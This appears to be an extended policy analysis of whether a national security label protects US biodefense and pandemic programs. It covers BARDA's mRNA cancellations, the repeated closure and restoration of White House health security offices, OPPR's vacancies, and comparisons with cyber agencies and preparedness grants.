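On 5 August 2025 the health department announced that BARDA would wind down its development of mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of a virus so that the immune system learns to recognize it. This was the largest change to BARDA's work that year, and it did not involve the agency's budget. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. The department terminated some contracts, removed mRNA work from others and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It let a few projects in their final stages finish but said that BARDA would start no new mRNA projects.

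In May the department had already cancelled awards to Moderna, worth up to $766 million, for vaccines against bird flu and other flu strains that might cause a pandemic. That month it also announced a $500 million program to develop vaccines from whole inactivated viruses, a much older method.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. He argued that they carried more risks than benefits against these viruses and that the money should go to safer vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, gave a different reason. He wrote in the *Washington Post* that the technology had lost public trust, and that a vaccine many people refuse can't serve its purpose in an emergency.

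Kennedy's argument has some basis, since the vaccines' protection against COVID-19 infection faded within months and new variants weakened it further. But they protected people much better against severe illness and death, which matters most in a pandemic. Mutation also weakens flu vaccines made by older methods. Bhattacharya's point about trust is harder to dismiss, though critics replied that officials such as Kennedy had done much to reduce that trust.

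The main objection was that older methods of developing vaccines usually take longer. Moderna began testing its COVID-19 vaccine in people about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Chris Meekins, a preparedness official in Trump's first term, argued that the cancellations created a national security vulnerability, because the ability to produce vaccines quickly helps deter other countries from using biological weapons. Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chaired the Senate health committee, said Kennedy had wasted money already invested and conceded an important technology to China.

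Both men made the security argument to an administration of their own party, and it did not change the decision. In its 2027 request, ASPR still proposes vaccines on platforms that can "rapidly pivot" to any new threat, although the department gave up the technology that had so far met that goal fastest.

Kennedy did not need Congress for any of this, because appropriations pay BARDA to develop countermeasures without specifying the technology, and the government can normally end federal contracts when it chooses. A few months later Congress raised BARDA's budget by $35 million. BARDA kept its legal existence and funding, but Kennedy had reversed a central part of its work. In one sense the reversal did not require a new president, since BARDA had helped pay for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine during Trump's first term.

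### Who defends the budget

Companies that sell countermeasures have a direct interest in both programs, and their trade group, the Alliance for Biosecurity, sends funding requests to more than a hundred members of Congress. Its co-chair, Chris Frech, is a senior vice president of Emergent BioSolutions (Alliance for Biosecurity, 2026). Jack Kingston, who runs its secretariat, is a former Republican congressman who chaired the House subcommittee that writes the health department's budget.

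Stockpiled products expire, which gives their manufacturers a lasting reason to lobby. The Congressional Research Service found that the government had to buy 29 million doses of anthrax vaccine to keep at least 10 million in stock from 2006 to 2011. A supplier can therefore expect repeat orders while funding continues, but may have no other customer if funding stops.

The Alliance for Biosecurity has allies in both parties. In one statement, it thanked Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, for a letter on BARDA's importance, and Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, for supporting yearly increases. Federal health agencies have also argued that they need far more money to prepare for emergencies, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease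 center.

Lobbying has not won the companies all the funding they wanted. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2025) asked for $1.4 billion for BARDA and $1 billion for BioShield in fiscal year 2026. Congress provided 75 percent of the BARDA request and 85 percent of the BioShield request, and the group asked for the same amounts for 2027. For fiscal year 2025, a House subcommittee proposed increasing BARDA's funding by $85 million and the Senate committee proposed a $55 million increase, but Congress failed to agree on a regular health budget and kept both programs at the previous year's level.

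The industry's role makes it hard to attribute these budgets to the security label. Patashnik argues that policies last when organized groups would lose if they ended, and that would produce much the same record of steady contract funding, defended by the companies that hold the contracts. The label may have helped create those companies' business, since BioShield buys only against threats that Homeland Security has certified. But contractors defend the contracts they have or hope to win, and their support did not protect Moderna and the other mRNA developers once the health secretary decided that BARDA should buy something else.

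## White House pandemic offices, created and closed since 1998

Presidents of both parties have abolished or broken up a White House health security office three times since 1998, and each time the White House brought one back in response to a later attack or epidemic. These offices bought nothing, so unlike BARDA they had no contractors to defend them, and no statute established them until 2022. They did have a national security mission and, in most cases, a place on the NSC staff. Their history is therefore close to a test of whether the national security label alone can protect an office.

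### Three closures and three returns

Kenneth Bernard, a doctor in the US Public Health Service, joined President Clinton's NSC staff in August 1998 to work on international health threats and later led a new office there. The Bush administration closed the office in 2001, according to Roll Call's *White House preparedness for pandemic threat has faltered across four presidencies* (2020). After the anthrax letters that autumn, the White House reversed that decision. Bernard returned in November 2002, according to a Defense Science Board biography, as senior director for biodefense on the Homeland Security Council, which Bush had set up alongside the NSC. His office had five people.

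Obama merged the staffs of the two councils in 2009 and divided the health security work among three NSC directorates, which dealt with resilience, international development and nonproliferation. None focused mainly on outbreaks. A flu pandemic began that spring, but the White House restored a separate office only in response to the later Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

Sources disagree about when the next office opened. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* gives 2014. FactCheck.org's *Dems Misconstrue Trump Budget Remarks* (2020) gives 2016, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies' 2018 commentary *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* gives the fall of 2016. The 2016 date is almost certainly right. Obama appointed Ron Klain in October 2014 to coordinate the Ebola response, but that job was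 temporary. Klain has written that Obama created the permanent NSC team after Klain had left the post and the West African epidemic had ended. The 2014 date probably refers to the epidemic or to Klain's appointment.

Klain's work shows how such an office can coordinate agencies. In 2014 several governors forced medical workers returning from West Africa into quarantine because the federal government had no clear rule on screening travelers. The solution was to route these travelers through five airports and have local health departments monitor them for 21 days. That required agreement from aviation officials, the border agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the health department and the states, and none of them could give orders to all the others. Jeremy Konyndyk, who led the US Agency for International Development's response to Ebola, described the episode in Just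 Security's *Lessons Ignored* and argued that only the White House could have settled it.

| Years | White House arrangement | Set up by | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | Health security post, later an office, on the NSC staff | Clinton | Bush closed it |
| 2002–2009 | Biodefense office on the Homeland Security Council | G. W. Bush | Obama split its work among three directorates |
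| 2016–2018 | NSC directorate for global health security and biodefense | Obama | Trump's national security adviser merged it with two others |
| 2018–2021 | NSC directorate for counterproliferation and biodefense | Trump | Biden restored a separate health security directorate |
| 2021–2025 | NSC directorate for global health security and biodefense | Biden | Empty by July 2025 |
| 2023–present | OPPR | Congress | Empty by the end of June 2025; one official arrived in July 2026 |

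All three closures before 2025 happened under a president from a different party than the one who had set up the office. That fits Lewis's finding that agencies are more likely to be ended after such a change. But hostility to the other party's work does not fully explain the closures, since Trump kept Obama's directorate for more than a year and chose its head himself.

Bernard blames the outlook of security officials. He told PBS NewsHour in *Why U.S. national security community has never prioritized public health until now* that nobody would have abolished the NSC's office of Russian affairs just because a new official wasn't interested in Russia. But each new foreign policy chief regarded disease as a matter for the health department. Bernard ran two of the offices that presidents closed, so he has a stake in the argument. Still, his account fits the role that securitization theory gives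 to the audience. The audience here was a small group of officials who could rearrange the staff without asking Congress, and many of them did not accept the security claim.

### The reorganization of May 2018

John Bolton became Trump's national security adviser in April 2018. The next day Tom Bossert resigned, reportedly under pressure. Bossert was the homeland security adviser and would have led the response to a biological attack or epidemic. On 9 May, a day after the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an Ebola outbreak, Timothy Ziemer lost his job as head of the global health security directorate. Ziemer, a retired rear admiral, moved to the Agency for International Development, and Bolton did not replace him. Bolton combined the directorate with two others, on arms control and nonproliferation and on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. (He abolished the post of White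 House cybersecurity coordinator the same month.)

Within weeks, the think tank CSIS published a critique of the change by J. Stephen Morrison, who runs its global health program. He argued that the directorate had given health security staff direct access to senior officials, and that without it, it was unclear who would take charge in an outbreak. He conceded that Ziemer's team was still in the White House and that Trump's budget added $51 million for work on outbreaks abroad. Beth Cameron, who had led the directorate under Obama, wrote in March 2020 that closing it had made it unclear how the government would coordinate its response to a pandemic. She argued that the country lost valuable time when the new coronavirus appeared.

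The main defense of the merger came from Tim Morrison (no relation to the other Morrison cited here), who led the merged directorate for a year. In *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office* (2020), he said that he had inherited a strong biodefense staff and that combining related specialists made them more effective. His team drafted the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018 and an executive order on flu vaccines, and it coordinated the US response to Ebola in Congo. He also argued that the NSC staff had grown too large under Obama, a view that some of Obama's own officials shared. In a Daily Signal interview, *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*, he added that the merger removed layers between the specialists and their superiors.

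On staffing, Tim Morrison is mostly right. The NSC's spokesman said that the White House had cut no positions at director level, the rank of most of its specialists, and J. Stephen Morrison also says the team stayed. Democrats who said in 2020 that Trump had fired the whole pandemic team were wrong. But the team was split up. According to the Sabin Center, some members moved to a unit that dealt with international organizations, so the claim that Bolton simply combined three directorates into one is incomplete.

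The critics have the better case on seniority. Before May 2018, one senior director worked only on health security and biodefense. Afterwards, the senior director responsible for these areas also covered nuclear arms control and terrorism, and everyone who worked full time on disease was at least one rank lower. Konyndyk said the remaining specialists were highly capable but had little access to decision-makers.

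The 2018 strategy also moved formal leadership of biodefense out of the White House to a cabinet-level committee led by the health secretary, Alex Azar. Bernard doubted this would work because a health secretary has no power over the secretary of defense, who might not even return his calls. Azar delegated daily coordination to Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary who had more influence when he succeeded Bernard in the Bush White House. J. Stephen Morrison, who wanted to protect the White House role, had worried in 2018 that the strategy, already nine months late, might not appear at all. It was published that year but weakened that role.

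Many people in both parties wanted the old arrangement back before COVID-19 appeared. In November 2019, a CSIS commission of lawmakers and experts urged the White House to restore health security leadership at the NSC. A Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed a law to require that an NSC official of senior director rank or higher lead the work. On 18 February 2020, 27 senators asked the national security adviser to appoint a new specialist. The White House did not make these changes before the pandemic reached the United States.

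### The early response to COVID-19

*Historically Unprepared* (2022), from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, is the fullest account of the government's first actions. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after more than 90 interviews and briefings. It is highly critical of Trump, but parts of it weaken the argument that the reorganization caused the failures.

The White House had early warning of the pandemic. The health department told the NSC about a suspected new coronavirus on 3 January 2020. Later that month, the deputy national security adviser heard directly from Chinese scientists that the virus was spreading out of control and that about half of the cases came from people without symptoms. One warning was to think of the worst flu pandemic on record, in 1918, rather than the SARS outbreak of 2003, which was contained. Trump received this information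 immediately but did not announce nationwide measures to slow the virus until 16 March, 55 days after the first confirmed US case.

Some of the worst problems were also beyond the control of a small White House office. The CDC's faulty test kits delayed testing by at least three weeks. The Strategic National Stockpile held 12.5 million of the masks health workers needed, many of them expired, while the CDC had estimated that a pandemic would require at least 1.7 billion. The shortage dated from the 2009 flu pandemic, because the government never replaced the protective equipment it used then.

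Cameron's argument is stronger on coordination. Between 14 January and 19 March, leadership of the response passed from the NSC to the health department, then to Vice President Mike Pence and finally to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had never led the response to an infectious disease. Azar learned of Pence's appointment only shortly before the public did. Kadlec learned from a news report that he would lead his own department's response. Kyle McGowan, then the CDC's chief of staff, called the constant changes one of the response's biggest failings. An experienced directorate might have reduced the confusion, since its main purpose was to settle who does what. But the White House decided to change leaders, and no senior director could have overruled the president.

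Nobody can know whether Ziemer or a successor would have persuaded Trump to act sooner. The government never faced a pandemic while the original directorate existed, so there is no earlier response to compare. A 2019 exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic starting in China, exposed confusion about who was in charge and shortages of supplies. Its lessons seem not to have reached Trump's most senior officials. A senior director with no other responsibilities might have pressed those lessons on the cabinet, though Roll Call found it unclear whether this would have made a difference. Bolton cited the Ebola outbreak in Congo as proof that the merged staff worked well, but that outbreak posed little threat inside the United States, and Konyndyk noted that many experts had criticized the US response to it.

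Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, told Congress in March 2020 that he would not necessarily call the office's closure a mistake, but that "it would be nice if the office was still there."

### Pandemic work inside a weapons directorate

The merger moved pandemic specialists closer to arms control and terrorism, which are traditional concerns of national defense. If a security label protects a program, this should have made the pandemic work safer, and there is some evidence that it did. The White House continued to shrink the NSC staff after Tim Morrison left in 2019, but he wrote that these cuts had not affected the biodefense staff.

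Konyndyk objected that a directorate focused on weapons of mass destruction was a poor substitute for one that prepared for natural epidemics at home and abroad. Defending against an attack and preparing for a new flu strain both require vaccines and hospital beds, but only the second depends on helping poor countries detect outbreaks early. The merged staff still worked on natural disease, as the flu vaccine order and the Ebola response show. But no public record shows how they divided their time, so it is hard to tell how much their work narrowed.

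The reorganization is therefore mixed evidence on whether the national security label protected pandemic work. The more military setting may have helped individual specialists keep their jobs, but the subject lost its own senior official. Pandemics had gained a place on the NSC staff because they were presented as a national security issue, but they then had to compete with North Korea and Iran for the attention of officials trained to focus on those countries.

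### What Congress added in 2022

On 20 January 2021, his first day in office, President Biden signed an executive order restoring the separate directorate for global health security and biodefense, with its own senior director. Jacobson (2021), in *Biden restores White House office for global health security*, expected no obstacles because the directorate was an internal White House body and the change did not need the consent of Congress. The next president could therefore also close it without that consent.

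Congress responded with the PREVENT Pandemics Act, part of a large spending law of December 2022. The act created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), which a president could not abolish alone. OPPR took over the work of the White House teams on COVID-19 and mpox. It was separate from the NSC directorate, though news reports often treat it as the directorate renamed. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general, led both under Biden, according to HSToday.

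The law appears in the U.S. Code under *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, and most of its requirements are duties of the office's director. The director must:

- advise the president on pandemics and coordinate the departments that prepare for them;
- serve on the National Security Council and lead a working group of departments;
- share the leadership of the body that coordinates federal work on medical countermeasures;
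- name a contact for industry within ten days of the start of a federal response to a serious biological threat;
- report to Congress every two years on biological threats and the government's readiness for them.

The statute that created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) gave it an explicit security purpose, repeatedly referring to biological threats "that may impact national security." OPPR's director also had a seat on the National Security Council. Presidents had three times removed a separate health security office from that council.

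The law's staffing requirements are much weaker. The president appoints the director, but there is no deadline for doing so. The director "may" hire up to 25 employees but doesn't have to hire any, and the section provides no funding. It also doesn't require the Senate to confirm the director, although the next section of the code requires confirmation for the health department's preparedness chief. A president can therefore fill the post in a day, but senators can't question a nominee or withhold a confirmation vote if the White House neglects the office.

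### How the office emptied

Accounts of OPPR's size differ. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reported a peak of 15 employees in 2024. TIME counted 18 staff in January 2025, and a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that it had grown to more than 20 experts. The sources may have counted different groups, because the law lets the office use consultants and staff borrowed from other agencies as well as its own employees.

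The office lost most of its staff during the handover. The director and deputy director were political appointees, who normally leave with their president, and the career staff were on temporary assignments from other agencies. TIME reported that more than half of the 18 staff would be gone by Inauguration Day. The new administration inherited six, according to Think Global Health, and all six had left by the end of June 2025. The White House could empty the office without layoffs by leaving posts unfilled as people's assignments ended.

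In an April 2024 interview with TIME, Trump had called the office a "way of giving out pork" and said he would probably disband it because the country had learned a lot and could mobilize when necessary. Saving money can't have been an important reason, since the office cost about $2 million in 2024 and Biden had asked Congress for $6.2 million for 2025.

The administration appointed a specialist, Gerald Parker, to the NSC rather than OPPR. He became senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response in early 2025. Several outlets, including NOTUS, have described him as OPPR's director, but the office's former leader, whose account is more specific, says Parker never held that post. Parker's small team gradually left, and he resigned in July.

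By then the White House had two empty pandemic offices. Congress had established OPPR by law, while the NSC office existed at the president's discretion. They make a useful comparison because they had the same mission under the same president. The statute preserved OPPR's legal existence but not its staff or most of its function. In its first six months, the administration put more effort into the NSC office, perhaps because a president has more control over the NSC staff.

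*Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an article by *Washington Post* reporters that The Philadelphia Inquirer published in August 2026, describes a wider loss. Former officials told the reporters that as many as 30 people in the White House had worked on biological security under Biden, but that at times in the second Trump administration nobody there worked on it full time. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time worker from the research organization RAND and two CIA employees with little background in the field. The officials spoke anonymously, but most had worked for both Biden and Trump, which makes partisanship a less likely motive. A White House official did not answer questions about the staffing and said that the administration's commitment to biological safety was clear.

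Staff shortages may have delayed policy. Trump ordered a revised rule on screening people who buy synthetic genetic material, which an attacker could use to make a pathogen. The rule was due in August 2025 and had not appeared a year later. New rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous also came out late, in the summer of 2026. A former official told NOTUS that these policies stalled because the people responsible kept changing. The administration instead blamed the Biden-era screening policy, which it considered inadequate and technically limited.

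### Why a court is unlikely to order the office staffed

It is hard to think of anyone whom OPPR's vacancies have injured in a way that would allow a lawsuit to make a president fill them. The 1973 ruling against President Nixon involved grant recipients and employees who stood to lose money and jobs, but OPPR gives no grants, and its borrowed staff returned to their own agencies when their assignments ended. Courts normally don't accept a complaint based on a fear that everyone shares, such as the fear that the country is less ready for a pandemic. The lawsuit over CISA and social media failed at the Supreme Court for a similar reason.

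The law also sets no deadline for appointing a director, so a judge would have to decide how long a vacancy may last before it becomes illegal. The law caps the office's staff at 25, and having no employees does not violate that cap. The director is the one required to report to Congress, so if the post is vacant, it is unclear whom a court would order to write the report. People usually challenge the government's inaction under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Supreme Court held in 1992 that that act does not cover the president, who alone can appoint OPPR's director.

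The vacancies may still be unlawful. An article in Think Global Health argues that the administration failed in a legal obligation to maintain the office, which is a reasonable reading of a statute that says the office "shall be headed by a Director." Congress could hold hearings, set a minimum number of staff or make other White House funding conditional on an appointment, but nobody outside the government has a good way to enforce the obligation. When the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) began to investigate OPPR in July 2026, it requested the office's records rather than asking a court to order the president to hire anyone.

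### Developments since July 2026

OPPR had no staff for about a year. In early July 2026 the administration sent Sara Brenner, a health department official and former deputy head of the FDA, to lead it temporarily. By then the country had experienced a record measles outbreak and hantavirus cases on a cruise ship, and an Ebola outbreak in Congo was on course to become the largest ever recorded. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Former officials praised both appointments, but one told NOTUS that nobody could run OPPR alone.

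Brenner's appointment again followed an outbreak, as in 2002, 2016 and 2021. The statute may have made the appointment a little easier because the office and its powers still existed. But Biden had restored the NSC directorate in a day without a statute, so the statute saved little time. Neither the statute nor Biden's restoration brought back the people who had left. OPPR had written a playbook for responding to outbreaks and passed it to the NSC as OPPR's staff left. A former official believed that the administration had consulted the playbook but did not know how closely anyone was following it. One of the reports to Congress that the statute required was due at the end of June 2026, days before Brenner arrived.

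Concern that AI could help people make biological weapons has since added to pressure for more staff. In September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore the White House's biodefense capacity before the next crisis.

OPPR may already have lost its only known official. The health research group KFF's periodically updated tracker, *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, has listed Brenner as the office's director. On 30 November the administration named her acting commissioner of the FDA, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). Neither that article nor CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* mentions OPPR. It is unclear whether she will try to do both jobs, though running the FDA would leave little time for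 a second one. An acting commissioner can typically serve for about seven months.

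## Comparisons between similar programs under the same president

OPPR had no staff for about a year from mid-2025. Over the same period, the Office of the National Cyber Director had a Senate-confirmed leader. Congress created both White House offices to coordinate defense against a threat to the country, so the national security label can't explain why only OPPR was unstaffed.

Programs under the same president face the same hiring freeze, budget office and Congress, so these can't explain why one program did better than another. Programs in the same department also share a secretary and often an appropriations bill. But comparing two programs that both have the security label can't show whether they would have done worse without it. That requires a comparison with a program that lacks the label, and such programs usually differ in other ways too.

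Nobody assigned programs to departments or labels at random, so these comparisons are not experiments. Some also drew attention because their results were so lopsided, which makes them a poor guide to how often similar programs diverge this much.

### The cyber and pandemic posts in the White House

The White House lost its senior officials for cybersecurity and for pandemics about a week apart in May 2018. Obama had created the post of cybersecurity coordinator in 2009, and like the pandemic directorate, it existed at the president's discretion. When its last holder, Rob Joyce, was returning to the National Security Agency, John Bolton abolished the post instead of replacing him. The White House said it was removing a layer of management, much the same reason officials gave for merging the pandemic directorate. Bolton made this decision even though attacks by foreign governments on American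 computers are about as clear a security threat as a civilian office could handle.

Congress restored the cyber post first. A commission of lawmakers and experts recommended a national cyber director in March 2020, and the annual defense policy bill created the job on 1 January 2021, when Congress completed its override of Trump's veto. He had vetoed the bill over unrelated disputes, including one about legal protection for social media companies. Congress did not create the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) until it passed a spending law in December 2022, nearly three years after COVID-19 reached the United States. The national security label may have helped the cyber post, because it fits easily into a defense bill that Congress passes every year.

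The two laws differ in strength, and the second Trump administration treated the offices very differently.

| | National Cyber Director | OPPR |
|---|---|---|
| Senate must confirm the director | Yes | No |
| Most staff the law allows | 75 | 25 |
| First leader under the second Trump administration | Sean Cairncross, confirmed in August 2025 | Sara Brenner, sent temporarily in July 2026 |

The staff limits are maximums, so the cyber office may have far fewer than 75 people. OPPR was well below its limit in July 2026, when it had two employees, according to *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

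The cyber office also had more to do. Cairncross said in late 2025 that his office was preparing a national cyber strategy, and the administration published one in 2026. By August 2026 the White House was also starting a biosecurity initiative that involved its cybersecurity office and a senior health official, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which relayed reporting by Politico. Congress gave the job of coordinating departments against biological threats to OPPR.

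The stronger statute may have helped, since a president who must nominate someone for Senate confirmation has to think about the post. But it can't be the whole explanation, because CISA's director also requires Senate confirmation, and that post has been vacant since January 2025.

Trump's own views seem more important. He had called OPPR a source of pork and said he would probably close it. Cairncross, by contrast, had worked for the Republican National Committee and in Trump's first administration, although he had little background in cybersecurity. Officials may also find cyberattacks more convincing than disease as a national security threat, which was Kenneth Bernard's complaint about the people who closed his offices. In that case the label did matter, but it helped the cybersecurity office more than OPPR.

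### Homeland Security and other departments

CISA lost about a third of its staff while the department around it lost almost none. Baehler, in *Safeguarding the US Federal Government Workforce*, a policy brief from American University, gives these changes for 2025:

| Agency | Change in staff |
|---|---|
| Agency for International Development | −92% |
| Minority Business Development Agency | −51% |
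| Council on Environmental Quality | −51% |
| Federal Student Aid | −46% |
| All federal civilian employees | About −10% |
| Veterans Affairs | −6% |
| Homeland Security | −1% |

The figure for Homeland Security is close to the 2 percent loss that the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found for January to November. CISA's loss isn't strictly comparable because it covers a longer period, from September 2024 to March 2026, but the difference is too large for the dates to explain.

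Hiring for immigration enforcement distorts Homeland Security's average. Baehler notes that Immigration and Customs Enforcement reportedly grew by 120 percent by January 2026. That figure seems to count officers and agents, whose number rose from about 10,000 to 22,000 according to the department. Homeland Security has roughly 225,000 civilian employees, so a net loss of 1 percent is about 2,000 people. If the staff count included all 12,000 recruits, the rest of the department lost about 14,000 people, or 6 to 7 percent. This estimate is rough because many recruits may have joined after the count, but it suggests that most of Homeland Security shrank about as much as Veterans Affairs did, and that CISA lost a several times larger share of its staff.

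CISA and the immigration agency both have a security mission, and they have the same president, secretary and annual funding bill. But the president views them differently. Immigration was Trump's main campaign issue, while CISA had contradicted him about the 2020 election. The comparison is therefore good evidence that political alignment affected how the agencies fared. However, they also do very different work, and in 2025 Congress gave immigration enforcement a large sum outside the annual budget, so the immigration agency's growth reflects the wishes of Congress as well as the president.

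Baehler interprets the wider pattern in the same way, arguing that the administration made deep cuts to agencies it considered hostile and small cuts to those it favored. The Agency for International Development lost nearly all its staff, although presidents of both parties had justified foreign aid partly as keeping the country safe.

Even a nuclear weapons mission didn't prevent layoffs. In early 2025 the administration fired workers who oversaw the nuclear arsenal, in what Baehler describes as an accident. It also fired Agriculture Department employees who were managing the bird flu outbreak. Both sets of firings worried Republicans and Democrats in Congress, and the administration tried to bring the workers back. But agencies with no security mission reversed cuts too. The Education Department's civil rights office recalled 200 employees because its backlog was growing, and the agency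 that manages federal buildings rehired about 285. Officials seem to have reversed cuts when the damage became obvious, whatever the agency's mission.

Biodefense staff may have been cut more deeply than other staff in the health department. *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller, 2025) reported that in March 2025 the department announced a plan to shrink from 82,000 to 62,000 full-time employees. By November it had lost 18 percent of its workforce. ASPR, which contains BARDA, had reportedly lost 81 percent over the past year, by far the largest reduction in the department. The 81 percent figure comes from the *New York Times*, as cited in Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund ‘wasteful’* (2025).

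The 81 percent drop in ASPR's headcount is hard to reconcile with its budget documents, which show a steady 950 full-time equivalents (FTEs) for 2026 and 2027. One possible explanation is that ASPR's disaster medical teams rely on people who work for the government only when it deploys them. Personnel records count each of them as an employee, but they add little to FTEs, which measure staff time. If many of them left the rolls, headcount could have collapsed while the permanent staff shrank much less. The drop is therefore weak evidence that ASPR lost four-fifths of its capacity, but it doesn't suggest that a security mission protected the agency from cuts either.

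Health programs without a security mission also kept their budgets but lost staff. Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) describes programs on Alzheimer's disease, drowning and rape prevention that Congress still funds but that have too few people left to function. Democrats say this is illegal. CISA and OPPR similarly lost staff but still exist in law, and CISA kept most of its money. A president's control over staffing seems to weaken programs whether or not they are labeled national security.

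### Civilian and military spending

Some advocates expect a national security label to protect programs because Republicans rarely cut defense. Comparing civilian and military cyber programs can test whether that protection extends outside the Pentagon, since both defend against many of the same attackers and operate under the same president.

In its budget for fiscal year 2026, the administration sought more money for the Pentagon's cyberspace activities and less for civilian agencies' cybersecurity. The Pentagon requested about $15.1 billion, roughly 4 percent more than the approximately $14.5 billion it requested for 2025. For civilian agencies, the administration requested $11.7 billion, about 7 percent less than it then estimated they would spend in 2025. The civilian figures come from GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a market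 analysis for government contractors.

Civilian spending did not fall as the request implied. Later estimates show a slight rise in 2026.

| Fiscal year | Civilian cyber spending, billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12.3 | Revised estimate |
| 2026 | 12.5 | Estimate, $0.8 billion above the request |
| 2027 | 12.2 | Request |

The gap between military and civilian requests is consistent with the Pentagon being better protected than civilian security programs, but the two totals cover different work. The civilian total is mostly for departments to protect their own networks, while the Pentagon's also covers attacks on other countries' systems and the military's cyber forces. GovWin also says some civilian work may have moved into classified programs, in which case the civilian total would understate what the government spends.

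Civilian departments' cybersecurity budgets also moved in different directions. For 2027 the administration requested 33 percent more for cybersecurity at the Justice Department and 27 percent more at the State Department, but 7 percent less at Homeland Security, 10 percent less at the health department and 13 percent less at Veterans Affairs. All of this money is nominally for the same purpose, so the label can't explain such a wide range. Some of the changes are probably ordinary swings in technology purchases. Veterans Affairs, for instance, had received a 25 percent increase the year before.

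Working in a military organization did not protect senior officials from dismissal either. In April 2025 Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who led both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, the military's main cyber force.

In biodefense, the civilian side has grown faster. HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program* tracks the Pentagon's budget line for advanced development of defenses against chemical and biological weapons. The line barely changed between 2014 and 2019, at about $141 million, then rose to $247 million in 2024, an increase of 76 percent over the decade. BARDA's regular budget grew by 145 percent over the same ten years. Congress enacted $233 million for the Pentagon line in 2025, a cut of 6 percent, and the administration requested $247 million for 2026. This line is only one part of the military's program, but there is no sign in it that biodefense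 does better inside the Pentagon.

Military leaders may not regard biodefense as their job. Andrew Weber, who ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs under Obama, said that commanders generally think the health department should pay for much of the medical and laboratory work. He spoke to Roll Call for *Congress trims funding for Pentagon chem-bio programs* (2023), after lawmakers had cut the funding. Weber called it negligent to spend only a quarter of 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget on the mission. Every Pentagon program has a security label, so the label can't help a small program compete with submarines and fighter aircraft for money.

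### Countermeasures and preparedness grants

The health department's purchases of vaccines and drugs have done much better than its grants to states and hospitals, although both grew out of the same events. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters, Congress began paying states, through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to prepare for emergencies. It also created the Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals and ambulance services plan for large numbers of casualties. These two programs and a related laboratory program were the department's main sources of general preparedness grants. By GAO's count, the department awarded about $18 billion for such work through 2017, with mixed results.

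The grants shrank under both parties. The CDC program received $940 million in fiscal year 2002, and by 2017 its funding had fallen by 31 percent. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* reports a 40 percent drop because it measures from the program's peak in 2006. The hospital program's funding peaked at $515 million in 2003 and had fallen by half by 2017. Funding to develop and stockpile countermeasures stayed fairly stable over the same period.

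The gap has widened since then. The combined regular budget of BARDA and BioShield grew 86 percent, from about $1.02 billion in 2017 to $1.9 billion in 2026. The hospital program received $275.5 million in 2020, according to *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*, and $240 million for its grants in 2026. After inflation, those grants are worth about a quarter of what the whole program received in 2003.

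The administration's request for 2027 follows the same order of preference. The table uses figures from ASPR, in millions of dollars.

| Program | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 | 938 | −6% |
| BioShield | 850 | 725 | −15% |
| BARDA, excluding salaries | 944 | 654 | −31% |
| Hospital Preparedness Program grants | 240 | 0 | −100% |
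| Medical Reserve Corps | 6 | 0 | −100% |

(The stockpile's cut is smaller than it looks, because the request moves its salaries to another budget line. The Medical Reserve Corps organizes more than 260,000 volunteers who help in local emergencies.)

The administration had proposed the same for the hospital program a year earlier, calling it "wasteful and unfocused" and saying that states and cities should pay for their own plans. That argument has some force, since every state has reason to pay for prepared hospitals that benefit it. But officials in Texas, which received more than $20 million in 2025, and California, which received nearly $29 million, told Healthbeat that they could not easily replace the money. Congress kept the grants at $240 million for 2026. The administration says the program's work would move to the CDC's state grants in 2027, according to *President Trump Proposes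 Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026), from AABB, an association of blood banks. But its 2027 budget request would also cut the CDC's budget by about $475 million.

An appropriation also didn't guarantee that the money would arrive on time. States expected to start using their 2025 hospital grants in July, but the department held back most of the money until late September.

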